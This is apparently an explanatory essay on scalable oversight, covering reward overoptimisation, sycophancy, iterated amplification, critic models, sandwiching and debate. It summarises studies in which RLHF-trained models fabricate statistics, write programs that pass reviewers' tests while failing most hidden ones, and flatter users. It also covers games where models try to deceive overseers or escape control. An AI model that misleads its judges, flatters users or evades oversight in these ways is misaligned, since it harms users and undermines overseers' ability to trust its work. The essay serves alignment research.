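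Leike's later experience fits this account. By January 2026 he was at Anthropic, where researchers had spent much of the previous year on ways for people to supervise AI on "hard fuzzy tasks", which have no clear test of success. Leike wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that they hadn't made much progress. Their best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which they had reference answers didn't benefit from careful reasoning, so their methods could add little. He also noted that supervision is easier now, while people can still read and understand what models produce, than it will be once models go beyond human understanding.

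A task is easiest to check when someone can state completely what counts as a correct answer. This is possible for finding a Hamiltonian cycle but not for choosing the best refrigerator, and many tasks fall in between. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to build, though anyone can quickly see whether it works. That check covers only what a visitor can see, so it might miss a flaw that lets an attacker read private messages. A developer could try to rule out such flaws by proving that the code meets a precise specification, but as the discussion below Wentworth's essay points out, writing the specification can take as much work as writing the code.

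It also helps if the judge can check an answer in small pieces. Lean can check a very long proof because each step depends only on fixed rules and earlier results, and one invalid step is enough to reject the proof. Other work is harder to divide up, such as the discussion's example of a product built by 100 people that works only if all of them do their part correctly. If it fails, finding out whose part caused the failure may be a large project. Even when each piece is easy to check, the judge may not know where to look. In a talk called *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike said that he would find it much easier to confirm a bug that somebody had pointed out than to find it himself. Confirming that a program has no bugs requires checking all of it.

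Finally, the judge needs all the relevant facts. Everything needed to check a Hamiltonian cycle is on the map. A reader of a medical paper can look for suspicious statistics, but the paper may not contain enough information to show whether its result is true. Leike makes a similar point about dietary supplements, which often contain less of the active ingredient than the label claims. Buyers would need a laboratory to find out, and low-quality products fill the market.

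The physician who approves paroxetine has the same problem, because the evidence against the prescription is in hospital records the physician has never seen.

When people can't check a claim themselves, they often consider where it came from. Carlsmith gives the example of a detective who believes a suspect's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because the suspect probably couldn't have invented such a good story. If the suspect were vastly more intelligent, the same story would be much weaker evidence. Physicians also rely on the source when they trust a medical journal without repeating its experiments. They would have less reason to trust an unsupported warning from an AI whose training rewarded it for convincing physicians.

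## What happens when a model is optimised against a fallible judge

Training a model on a judge's approval changes which answers the judge sees. The model gives more of whatever the judge approves, including the mistakes the judge misses. A judge who approves most correct answers and rejects most wrong ones from an untrained model may therefore do badly on a trained model's answers.

### Goodhart's law

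Goodhart's law goes back to the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways a measure and a goal can diverge. In acceptance-based training, the measure is the judge's approval and the goal is a correct answer.

In the *regressional* variant, the measure is the goal plus random noise, so the highest-scoring answers score well partly because they are good and partly because they are lucky. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, calculate how much of a high score reflects quality. If quality and noise both follow a bell curve and vary equally, an answer that scores four points above average is on average only two points better. Choosing higher-scoring answers still gives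 better ones, but the improvement is smaller than the difference in scores.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when extreme errors in the judge's scores are more common than extremely good answers, a higher score can go with lower quality among the highest-scoring answers.

In the *extremal* variant, optimisation produces answers unlike those used to check the measure. For example, if longer answers tend to be better within the ordinary range, a reward model could learn to score them higher. A language model trained on that reward may then write answers far longer than any the judges saw, past the point where extra length helps.

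In the *causal* variant, someone changes the measure without changing what it was supposed to track, like a teacher who raises test scores by altering the grades. In the *adversarial* variant, someone with different goals exploits the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a possibly untrue story in which the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect the reward.

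### Why accuracy rises and then falls

Suppose a model gives three kinds of answer to a difficult question. Correct answers make up 30%, and the judge accepts them 90% of the time. Plainly wrong answers make up 60%, and the judge accepts them 10% of the time. The other 10% are persuasive but wrong, and the judge accepts them 95% of the time, slightly more often than it accepts correct ones.

In each round of training, the judge's acceptance rates change the mix:

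new share = old share × acceptance rate ÷ average acceptance rate

The judge accepts 42.5% of all answers at the start, so the correct share after one round is 0.30 × 0.90 ÷ 0.425, or about 64%. Repeating the calculation gives these figures:

| Rounds | Correct | Plainly wrong | Persuasive but wrong | Judge's approval of all answers | Judge's approval of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 60% | 10% | 43% | 22% |
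| 1 | 64% | 14% | 22% | 80% | 62% |
| 3 | 72% | 0% | 28% | 91% | 94% |
| 20 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 92% | 95% |
| 50 | 17% | 0% | 83% | 94% | 95% |

Accuracy rises at first because most of the answers are plainly wrong and the judge is good at rejecting those. After three rounds, the plainly wrong answers have almost disappeared, leaving mainly correct answers and persuasive wrong ones. The ratio of persuasive wrong answers to correct ones grows by about 5.6% each round (0.95 ÷ 0.90 = 1.056), so it roughly triples in 20 rounds. The judge's approval rate keeps rising throughout, so someone who watched only that rate would think the model was still improving.

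Making the persuasive answers rarer only delays the fall. If they made up 0.1% of answers at the start instead of 10%, they would overtake the correct ones after about 105 rounds instead of 20.

With unlimited training, the model would answer each question with whichever of its possible answers the judge accepts most often. Its accuracy would then be the share of questions on which that answer is correct. So the limit depends on whether the judge accepts a wrong answer more often than the correct one, not on whether the judge could have produced the correct one. If a judge can't find a single Hamiltonian cycle but never approves a false one, the model can still reach 100%, provided it sometimes finds a correct one. The physician knows a lot about antidepressants but approves paroxetine more readily than any safer drug, so the model ends up always wrong on that question. This can happen simply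 because the judge already believes the wrong answer, even if nobody designed it to be persuasive.

Real training doesn't run in such neat rounds, but the mathematics is closely related. Developers usually maximise the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the initial model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the known best solution to that problem:

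new probability = initial probability × exp(s × reward) ÷ Z

Here s is the strength of the optimisation, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the reward is the logarithm of the acceptance rate, the formula describes exactly the example above, with s as the number of rounds.

Shapira and colleagues prove that a bad kind of answer becomes more common than it was at the start if its average value of exp(s × reward) is higher than that of the other answers. When optimisation is gentle (small s), this mostly depends on which kind has the higher average reward. When it is strong (large s), a few bad answers with very high rewards can be enough to make the bad kind more common. In the example, the judge accepts only 22% of wrong answers on average, so gentle optimisation makes wrong answers rarer, but strong optimisation makes them more common because the judge accepts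 a few of them 95% of the time.

### Measuring overoptimisation

*Overoptimisation* means training so hard against an imperfect reward that the reward keeps rising while true quality falls. To measure it, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a large reward model in place of human judges, because collecting enough human verdicts would have been expensive, and treated its scores as the true quality. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of those comparisons. They then optimised a language model against the proxies while tracking the gold score.

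They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, with no further training. The other method was reinforcement learning. In both, the gold score first rose and then fell, and the researchers found a formula for each:

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

R is the average gold score, with the initial model's score set to zero. The distance d measures how far the model's answers have moved from the initial model's. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1) ÷ n, using natural logarithms, so picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a divergence of 5.9 and a distance of 2.4. α measures how strongly optimisation raises the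 gold score at first, and β measures how quickly the gain diminishes. Both are fitted to the data, separately for each method and proxy.

The formulas give the distance at which to stop optimising, where the gold score peaks. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α ÷ 2β, and the score falls back to zero at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for instance, the peak is at d = 2.5, which means choosing among about 1,400 answers. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α ÷ β − 1).

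Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could withstand more optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model started with better answers and gained less, but did not overoptimise more. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

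Some training methods adjust the language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too, so leaving out the reward model doesn't prevent overoptimisation.

Gao and colleagues had found no clear rule for how the amount of human data affects the result. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found one:

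largest gain ≈ constant × √(the smaller of log M and K)

More optimisation helps as long as the KL divergence the developer allows from the initial model is below log M, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Beyond that, the reward model hasn't learned enough to guide optimisation, and the developer risks overoptimising. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the square root of log M predicted the best gain far better than M or its square root did. Under the simplest form of this rule, data has steeply diminishing returns, and going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the largest gain by only about 40%.

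The rule held when the researchers added random mistakes that changed about a third of the comparison labels. But in these experiments, as in Gao and colleagues', the gold score was correct by definition, so they measured how well a reward model copies its judge but not how often the judge is wrong. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work. In the example with three kinds of answer, more comparisons would only give the reward model a more precise estimate of how often the judge accepts persuasive wrong answers, which is 95% of the time.

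### When people are the judges

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model on human approval also makes it better at fooling people. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the usual name for reward-based training on human verdicts. The researchers used two tasks with known correct answers so they could compare people's verdicts with the truth.

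In the reading task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The judges were 35 native English speakers, many of them teachers, writers or editors. They could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the programming task, ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own tests. The judges earned more for correct verdicts, and they didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

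For the reading task, the researchers trained one model on a reward learned from people's verdicts on the same kind of question, and another on a reward learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies. They had too few human verdicts on programs, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available. This was similar to how the students usually wrote two or three simple tests per program.

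| Task and reward | Change in approval | Verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, same kind of question | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models were hardly more accurate after training. For the model trained on the Chatbot Arena reward, *The Policy Cliff* (2025) puts the drop in correctness at 1.8 points. The last column of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the judges approved many more wrong answers to the same questions after training.

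The judges' comments suggest why. Before training, the model often gave evidence unrelated to its answer, or switched from defending one option to defending the other. After training, it made up convincing statistics, picked out passages that seemed to support its answer and kept its argument consistent. The wrong programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, which these programs often passed. In one case, the untrained model's program failed the student's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set, while the trained model's program passed all the student's tests but only 26.8% of the full set.

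The students judging the programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so laziness doesn't explain their mistakes. Reinforcement learning itself wasn't the cause either, because when Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct, accuracy improved and the wrong answers misled people far less often.

The models were small, with seven billion parameters each, and the programming model was never trained on human verdicts. The judges had only minutes for each answer, and might have caught many of the mistakes if they had had a whole afternoon. But much of the human feedback that developers use comes from people who spend even less time on each answer.

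Later studies found similar effects. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of a model's answers that got the top rating to over 80%. In a simulated marketplace, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded models directly for changing a listener's beliefs. This made fabrication and other bad behaviour much more common, because the reward depended on how far the beliefs moved, not on how the model moved them. Giving the models explicit guidance on strategy, a better starting point and a reward that took honesty into account made them both better behaved and more persuasive, so persuading people doesn't require misleading them.

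### Sycophancy

An easy way to get a mistaken judge's approval is to agree with the mistake. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, for example by confirming a false belief or dropping a correct answer when the user objects.

Shapira and colleagues looked for signs that reward models encourage sycophancy. For factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On 30 to 40% of the questions, publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from a larger set made sycophancy more common on those questions and rarer on the others. Stronger optimisation against the same reward model can therefore help on some questions and harm on others.

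Human judges seem to prefer agreement only slightly. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large collections of human comparisons of replies. People preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in the third. The gap was often largest when the user was right, so agreement was appropriate.

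The collections differed most on false claims about morality and personal relationships. Judgements favoured agreement by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and went against it by 2.3 points in the third collection, which sampled people from five countries to study their values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the result depends on who judges and what they are asked to judge. They also point out that rewarding agreement with users who are right may teach a model that agreement itself earns a reward.

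A slight preference can still matter under strong optimisation. In the example with three kinds of answer, the judge favoured the persuasive wrong answers by only five percentage points, and they ended up as 83% of the total.

Researchers disagree about how much sycophancy comes from training on approval. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three models whose developers had published a version from each stage of training. They used three tests of sycophancy to compare the version trained to imitate good answers with the one trained on preferences afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The models were already about as sycophantic after the imitation stage as at the end. On a test of flattery in personal advice, one model's score rose from 41% to 77% during imitation training and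 then fell slightly.

Part of the disagreement may come from the tests. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that counting how often a model changes its answer does not separate how strongly the user's claim influences the model from how firmly the model initially held its answer. Later training mostly changes how firmly the model holds its answer.

These findings don't contradict Shapira and colleagues' theory, in which optimisation amplifies answers that the model already gives. If imitation has made a model sycophantic, strong optimisation has more sycophantic answers to amplify. The preference training in the three models may have been too mild, or its data too balanced, to amplify them much.

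Users' ratings would not correct the problem either. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model different instructions and measured its accuracy when a user repeatedly challenged its answers. Accuracy was 81.9% when the instructions put accuracy before agreement, 59.6% with no special instructions and 8.7% when they demanded agreement. In separate studies, about 400 people discussed policy with one version of the model or got its feedback on their emails. Participants rated the most accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. Training on those ratings would move the model away from accuracy, though perhaps not all the way to flattery, since people didn't rate the most sycophantic version above the ordinary one.

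### The mistakes that remain

One proposal for making future AI systems safe is to have today's systems do much of the research. People would review the work and use it to decide whether the next model is safe to release. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that this approach could produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment, even if no AI tries to sabotage the research.

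Bowkis and colleagues start their argument from tasks that people systematically misjudge, which might include deciding how well a laboratory test predicts a model's behaviour after release. If developers train an AI on human approval of its work on these tasks, training removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Human researchers also want their reviewers' approval, but Bowkis and colleagues think that research done by AI would be optimised for it much more heavily, so the remaining mistakes would be concentrated where reviewers are least likely to catch them.

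The example with three kinds of answer shows the same effect. The judge approves 22% of the wrong answers at the start and 94% after three rounds, even though the judge is no less careful than before.

Bowkis and colleagues add that an AI may make mistakes that no human would, so reviewers won't think to look for them. For example, it might put a test for hidden bad intentions in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. In most sciences, later experiments would expose many mistakes reviewers miss. But if a mistaken assessment leads to the release of a dangerous model, the model may cause harm before anyone finds the mistake.

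A developer could argue for optimising less. In the example, stopping after three rounds keeps the entire gain, from 30% to 72% correct. The developer might be able to find that point without knowing the correct answers. Approval rises by 37 percentage points in the first round, 10 in the second and only about one in the third, so stopping when approval levels off works well. Gao and colleagues' formulas also have a peak at which to stop, and Aouad and colleagues' rule can be used to estimate how far to optimise for a given amount of data.

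Stopping early keeps the gain in accuracy, but it doesn't stop mistakes from concentrating among the answers the judge approves. Over the first three rounds, wrong answers fall from 70% to 28% of the total. Yet wrong answers that the judge approves rise from 15.5% to 26.7% of the total, because the judge misses almost all the mistakes that remain. Its review has therefore almost stopped working as a check, although someone who uses only approved answers is still slightly better off, since 71% of them are now correct, up from 64%.

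It can also be hard to know when to stop optimising. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, approval rose while accuracy barely changed, so approval was a poor guide to when to stop, and there may have been little gain in accuracy to preserve by stopping early. Aouad and colleagues' rule allows more optimisation as the number of comparisons grows. This is safe if the judge's mistakes are random, but it can lower accuracy if they are systematic.

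Whether early stopping is good enough depends on what happens to the mistakes that get through. Going from 30% to 72% is a large improvement for a programming assistant whose users will discover most bugs later. But Bowkis and colleagues' objection still holds for a safety assessment that has to be right the first time.

They conclude that human approval alone is not a good enough training signal for such work. Developers would have to train on easier tasks and rely on the skill carrying over to harder ones, or help the judge to judge better. The judge wouldn't need to become able to answer the question. In the example, suppose the help lowered the judge's acceptance of persuasive wrong answers from 95% to 85% and changed nothing else. Accuracy would then keep rising with more training, to 90% after 20 rounds and 98% after 50.

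## Giving the judge help from other models

Another model could help the judge by pointing out persuasive mistakes. How good the answers can get would then depend on what the judge and that model can recognise together. But it needs training too, and somebody has to judge its work.

### Bootstrapping

Christiano's solution was to let Hugh use Arthur as the assistant. Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping* defines an action's rating as the one Hugh would give if asked to rate the action instead of letting Arthur take it. Hugh can consult the current version of Arthur while working out his rating. Those ratings train the next version, which Hugh consults when rating further actions, and the cycle repeats. Arthur is little help at first, so Hugh works out the early ratings himself.

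Each round has its own ceiling:

quality of the next Arthur's decisions ≤ min(next Arthur's ability, ability of Hugh helped by the current Arthur)

Suppose Hugh can look three moves ahead in chess, and Arthur learns to judge a position as well as Hugh does, but at a glance. Hugh can then look three moves ahead and ask Arthur about each position he reaches, so he effectively looks six moves ahead. The next Arthur learns to do that at a glance, and with its help Hugh can see nine moves ahead. By the seventh round, they would find a queen sacrifice that wins twenty moves later, which Hugh could not see on his own.

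In principle, this can go on until the available technology, rather than Hugh, limits what Arthur can do. But this only works if Hugh and Arthur together do better than Arthur alone in every round, and the next Arthur learns nearly everything they can do together.

### Splitting a question into parts

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned this idea into a training method called *iterated amplification*. A person splits a question into smaller ones, copies of the model answer those, and the person combines the answers. The developer then trains the model to give the combined answer directly. The improved model can answer harder subquestions, which lets the person answer harder questions.

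One of their test tasks used a rule that sends each of 64 numbers to another. The model had to say where a number ends up after applying the rule up to 63 times. To find where a number ends up after 12 applications, one can ask where it ends up after six, and then where that result ends up after six more. Questions about two or three applications need only a few look-ups, so the model learned those first. It could then help with questions about four to seven applications, and so on up to 63.

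On five tasks of this kind, the method worked almost as well as training on correct answers, though it needed about twice as much computation per question. It needed only 6,000 to 24,000 examples from the researchers of how to split a question, whereas training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples.

These experiments used a simple program to split up the problems, so they don't show whether people can split up real ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest how a person might compare two designs for a public transport system. Copies of the model could estimate the costs, look for risks and work out how well each design serves different passengers, and the person would weigh up the results. The split doesn't have to be efficient, because the model can still learn from the result if a person with ten copies of it does only 10% better than one copy.

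Some questions may not split into parts. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* asks whether a group of people could solve a textbook mathematics problem if none of them knew the subject and each had only 15 minutes with the book. The parts may also have to be very small, because a copy of the overseer that was persuaded by a misleading argument could pass it on to other copies. Christiano therefore suggested that what the overseer reads at one time should be one of about 100 million possible inputs, roughly the number of two-word phrases, so that developers could check that none of them misleads it in this way. But an overseer who sees only fragments can't use knowledge that people apply without being able to explain it, such as how to recognise a cat.

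Christiano replied with a game in which two players argue about what a picture shows. For example, one player says it shows a cat because it has pointed ears, then supports this by saying that two lines meet at a certain angle, and so on down to a single pixel, which the judge may look at. After three rounds of the game, he believed that an honest player could win quite easily, and that amplification could therefore classify pictures. Three rounds are little evidence, and pictures may be an easier case than other questions, because every claim about a picture can be reduced to claims about a fixed set of pixels.

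Splitting a question badly can produce a wrong answer even when every part is answered correctly. Suppose the physician asks one copy of the model whether paroxetine raises blood sugar and another whether pravastatin does. Both correctly answer no, and the physician wrongly concludes that the prescription is safe. To catch the error, somebody has to ask about the two drugs together. An assistant with access to the patient records could routinely check every pair of drugs, but ten drugs make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three.

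### Help with judging

*Recursive reward modelling*, which Leike and colleagues proposed, applies the same idea to rewards. People first train a model on tasks they can judge without help. That model then helps them judge a second model's work on harder tasks, the second helps them judge a third's, and so on.

Leike and colleagues give the example of training a model to write a fantasy novel. Reading and rating whole novels would take people too long, but other models could help by summarising the plot, checking the grammar and describing how the characters develop. These jobs are easier than writing a novel, and most educated people could do them, so people could train the helper models directly.

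The method assumes that helping to judge a task is easier than doing it, and that the judge's checks cover everything that matters. If nobody checks whether a novel's plot contradicts itself, for example, the model may learn to write novels with contradictory plots. Leike and colleagues suggest having one model list what to check and another look for gaps in the list. The method also requires that mistakes in judging one model don't lead to larger mistakes in judging the next, which they call an important open question.

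### How errors build up

Suppose each level of assistants preserves 98% of the correct judgements from the level below. After ten levels, about 82% survive (0.98¹⁰ = 0.817).

The loss is larger if each judgement depends on several others. In the task with 64 numbers, most questions require two correct answers from the level below. If the model gets 98% of the easiest questions right and makes no new mistakes when combining answers, its accuracy falls to 96% at the second level, 92% at the third, 85% at the fourth and 72% at the fifth. Christiano and colleagues found that combined answers were slightly less accurate than their parts. The loss was small because their system quickly came close to 100% on the easiest questions.

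Checking at each level could stop the decline if the checks also catch mistakes inherited from earlier levels. Suppose new errors affect 2% of correct judgements at each level. If a check then corrects half of all wrong judgements, old and new, accuracy never falls below 98%, however many levels there are. If it corrects half of the new errors but none of the inherited ones, about 90% of judgements are right after ten levels and 61% after fifty. The check must also leave correct judgements alone, since overturning 2% of them would do as much damage as the original errors.

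Leike and colleagues suggest using groups of models, or training models to look for mistakes. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version of amplification in which a person, helped by the current model, inspects the model whenever training changes it.

These checks work much less well if the checkers share the mistakes they are meant to catch. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and models that learn from one another's judgements may become even more alike. If half of the new errors come from a misconception that every checker shares, only 90% of judgements are right after ten levels, even if the checkers correct all the other errors.

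### Critics that point out flaws

Researchers have tested simpler kinds of help, with a single level of assistance. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model at OpenAI to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. When asked to find as many flaws as they could in a summary, people who saw eight of the model's critiques found about 50% more than people without help. When the model had written the summary, people found flaws in 78% of cases with its critiques, compared with 54% without them.

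People who see more critiques might accept more bad ones. To test this, the researchers asked writers to hide a flaw in some summaries. Readers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers considered 71% of the critiques from assisted readers valid, and 73% of those from unassisted readers, so the extra critiques were about as good as the others.

Saunders and colleagues also compared how well a model could detect that a summary was flawed with how well it could describe what was wrong. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but the researchers saw no clear sign that the gap between the two abilities was closing. The models apparently still had relevant knowledge that their critiques left out.

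Two years later, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to critique computer programs. Contractors added subtle bugs to programs that ChatGPT had written, then ranked critiques of the altered programs, and CriticGPT's reward was based on these rankings. The contractors knew where the bug was, so they could easily tell whether a critique had found it. Critics trained without these planted bugs did much worse.

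On programs with naturally occurring bugs, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also found many more planted bugs than human reviewers, who typically had five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program. But it invented more bugs than they did. People working with CriticGPT invented fewer bugs than CriticGPT alone, and their reviews were about as thorough.

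The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a human had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second person who saw the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second person lowered the rating of "flawless" answers that much only 6% of the time. The 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, so the comparison isn't quite even, but the critic is meant to pick out suspicious answers.

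McAleese and colleagues did not train a new ChatGPT on the improved verdicts, so they didn't test whether its answers would get better. They warn that critics might remove some human biases but add new, consistent ones. Training could amplify these new biases.

The judge may also need help to assess a critique. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) proposes having critics criticise critiques. It reports that criticising a critique was easier than writing one in experiments with people and models, and that further levels of criticism can be easier still.

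### Testing the help on people who don't know the answer

To find out whether an assisted judge is right, researchers need someone who knows the answer. Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* proposes a method called sandwiching. People with less expertise work with a model that knows more than they do but less than a group of experts. The experts take no part until they assess the results. For example, people without medical training might try to get sound medical advice from a model without consulting a doctor or a medical book.

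In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version at Anthropic, using recorded answers in place of experts. Participants answered multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects, or questions about a 5,000-word story that they had five minutes to read. They could talk to a chatbot as much as they liked.

| | Exam questions | Questions about a story |
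|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts or untimed readers, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The participants beat the model partly because they learned when to trust it. Some asked it for individual facts before asking the whole question, or restarted the conversation to see whether it would contradict itself. But they also accepted false claims that sounded plausible. On the 84 exam questions where the group's confidence was at the maximum, it was right only 81% of the time.

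The experiment was small, with four people per task. The researchers left out a fifth person from each group who did better than the model without help. They also showed participants the correct answer after each question, which a real judge of a superhuman model would not have.

One commenter on Cotra's proposal doubts that sandwiching will be easy, because people have faced the same problem for centuries. For example, a business owner who knows little law has to work with a lawyer who doesn't know exactly what the owner wants. The commenter expects an owner who also knows the law to get a much better contract. Cotra thinks a method that works across many subjects and levels of expertise has a good chance of still working once models are slightly better than the best humans.

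*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from Google DeepMind, compared human judges with a model at checking facts in 1,918 sentences written by AI. The model was right 87.7% of the time, individual judges 75.1%, and a majority vote among the judges 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the model was least confident, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%. Using the judges' majority verdicts for those sentences and the model's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

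Showing people only the evidence the model had found raised accuracy further, to 91.3%. When they also saw its explanation, verdict and confidence, they relied on it too much. As people gained practice, the evidence stopped helping, and help that pointed more strongly to an answer made them less accurate. Combining people and models worked because they tended to make different mistakes, which is harder to achieve when every judge is a similar model.

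### When the model is much stronger than its overseer

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes as the gap in ability between overseer and opponent grows. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent from deceiving it or escaping its control. They rated each model's general ability and its skill in each role in Elo points, as in chess. A player 400 points ahead should win about 91% of the time.

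From these results, they estimated how often an overseer would succeed against an opponent 400 points stronger in general ability. The estimate was 9.4% in a simulated escape from an AI company, 10.0% for finding malicious code, and 13.5% for Mafia, a party game in which villagers look for a hidden killer. For a judge deciding a debate, it was 51.7%, hardly better than tossing a coin. The estimates were lower for larger gaps in ability.

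These estimates already allow for bootstrapping, in which an overseer checks a slightly stronger model, which then checks a stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Suppose the overseer has a 400-point advantage in the game when both sides are equal in general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill. Against an opponent 800 points higher in general ability, the overseer succeeds 9% of the time in one step. With four steps of 200 points, each succeeds 76% of the time, and all four succeed 33% of the time. With eight steps of 100 points, each succeeds 85% of the time, but all eight succeed only 27% of the time. If the overseer has no advantage at equal ability, adding steps always lowers the overall chance of success.

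The task's design therefore matters, as does the gap. In debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. With malicious code, the attackers gained more from general ability, mainly because their code worked more often rather than because they hid it better.

The games are much simpler than real oversight. The researchers instructed the models to deceive, and their calculation treats the steps as independent, although one mistake could make the next more likely. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) combines statistical calibration with methods for making an agent act cautiously, to give formal guarantees when the agent is used after training. This could limit the harm from a bad training signal, but wouldn't improve the signal.

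### Does the assistant have to be trustworthy?

*Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* objects that the argument for these methods is somewhat circular. The new model is supposed to be safe because a safe assistant helped judge it, but nobody has shown how to build the first safe assistant. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) adds that an assistant with hidden biases could judge badly, and that a more powerful model could exploit it.

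Recursive reward modelling starts with an assistant that people train on tasks they can judge unaided. They can measure its accuracy on those tasks, but this doesn't guarantee that it will be honest on tasks they can't check. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers letting AI systems do nearly all the work of training their successors. It argues that these systems must not be scheming against people, and must be well-intentioned and competent enough for the job.

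*Quick thoughts* suggests releasing a system only if people judge it safe both with and without AI help, which would limit the damage a bad assistant could do. But applying the same rule to individual answers would bring back much of the original limit. It would rule out paroxetine, which the assisted physician rejects, but also a move like AlphaGo's Move 37, which an unaided person might have marked down.

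An assistant can also be useful without being trustworthy, if the judge can check what it says. A programmer can run the code to confirm a bug that CriticGPT reports, and the people in Jain and colleagues' study could read the evidence themselves. But the judge can't check what the assistant leaves out. If the assistant doesn't mention blood sugar, the physician still prescribes paroxetine. To be sure nothing important is missing, the judge and assistant together would need to know everything relevant that the model knows. Developers can at least discourage silence by rewarding the critic for winning against the model that wrote the answer.

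## How debate works and what it can decide in theory

Debate rewards a model for pointing out what its opponent got wrong or left out. Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 for questions whose answers people can't check directly. The two debaters can be copies of one model, which keeps them equally capable.

### The rules of the game

1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each debater states its answer. The two answers may be the same.
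3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the debate and picks the winner.

The game is *zero-sum*, meaning one debater gains exactly what the other loses. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seemed honest, but then both could be rewarded for telling the same consistent lie.

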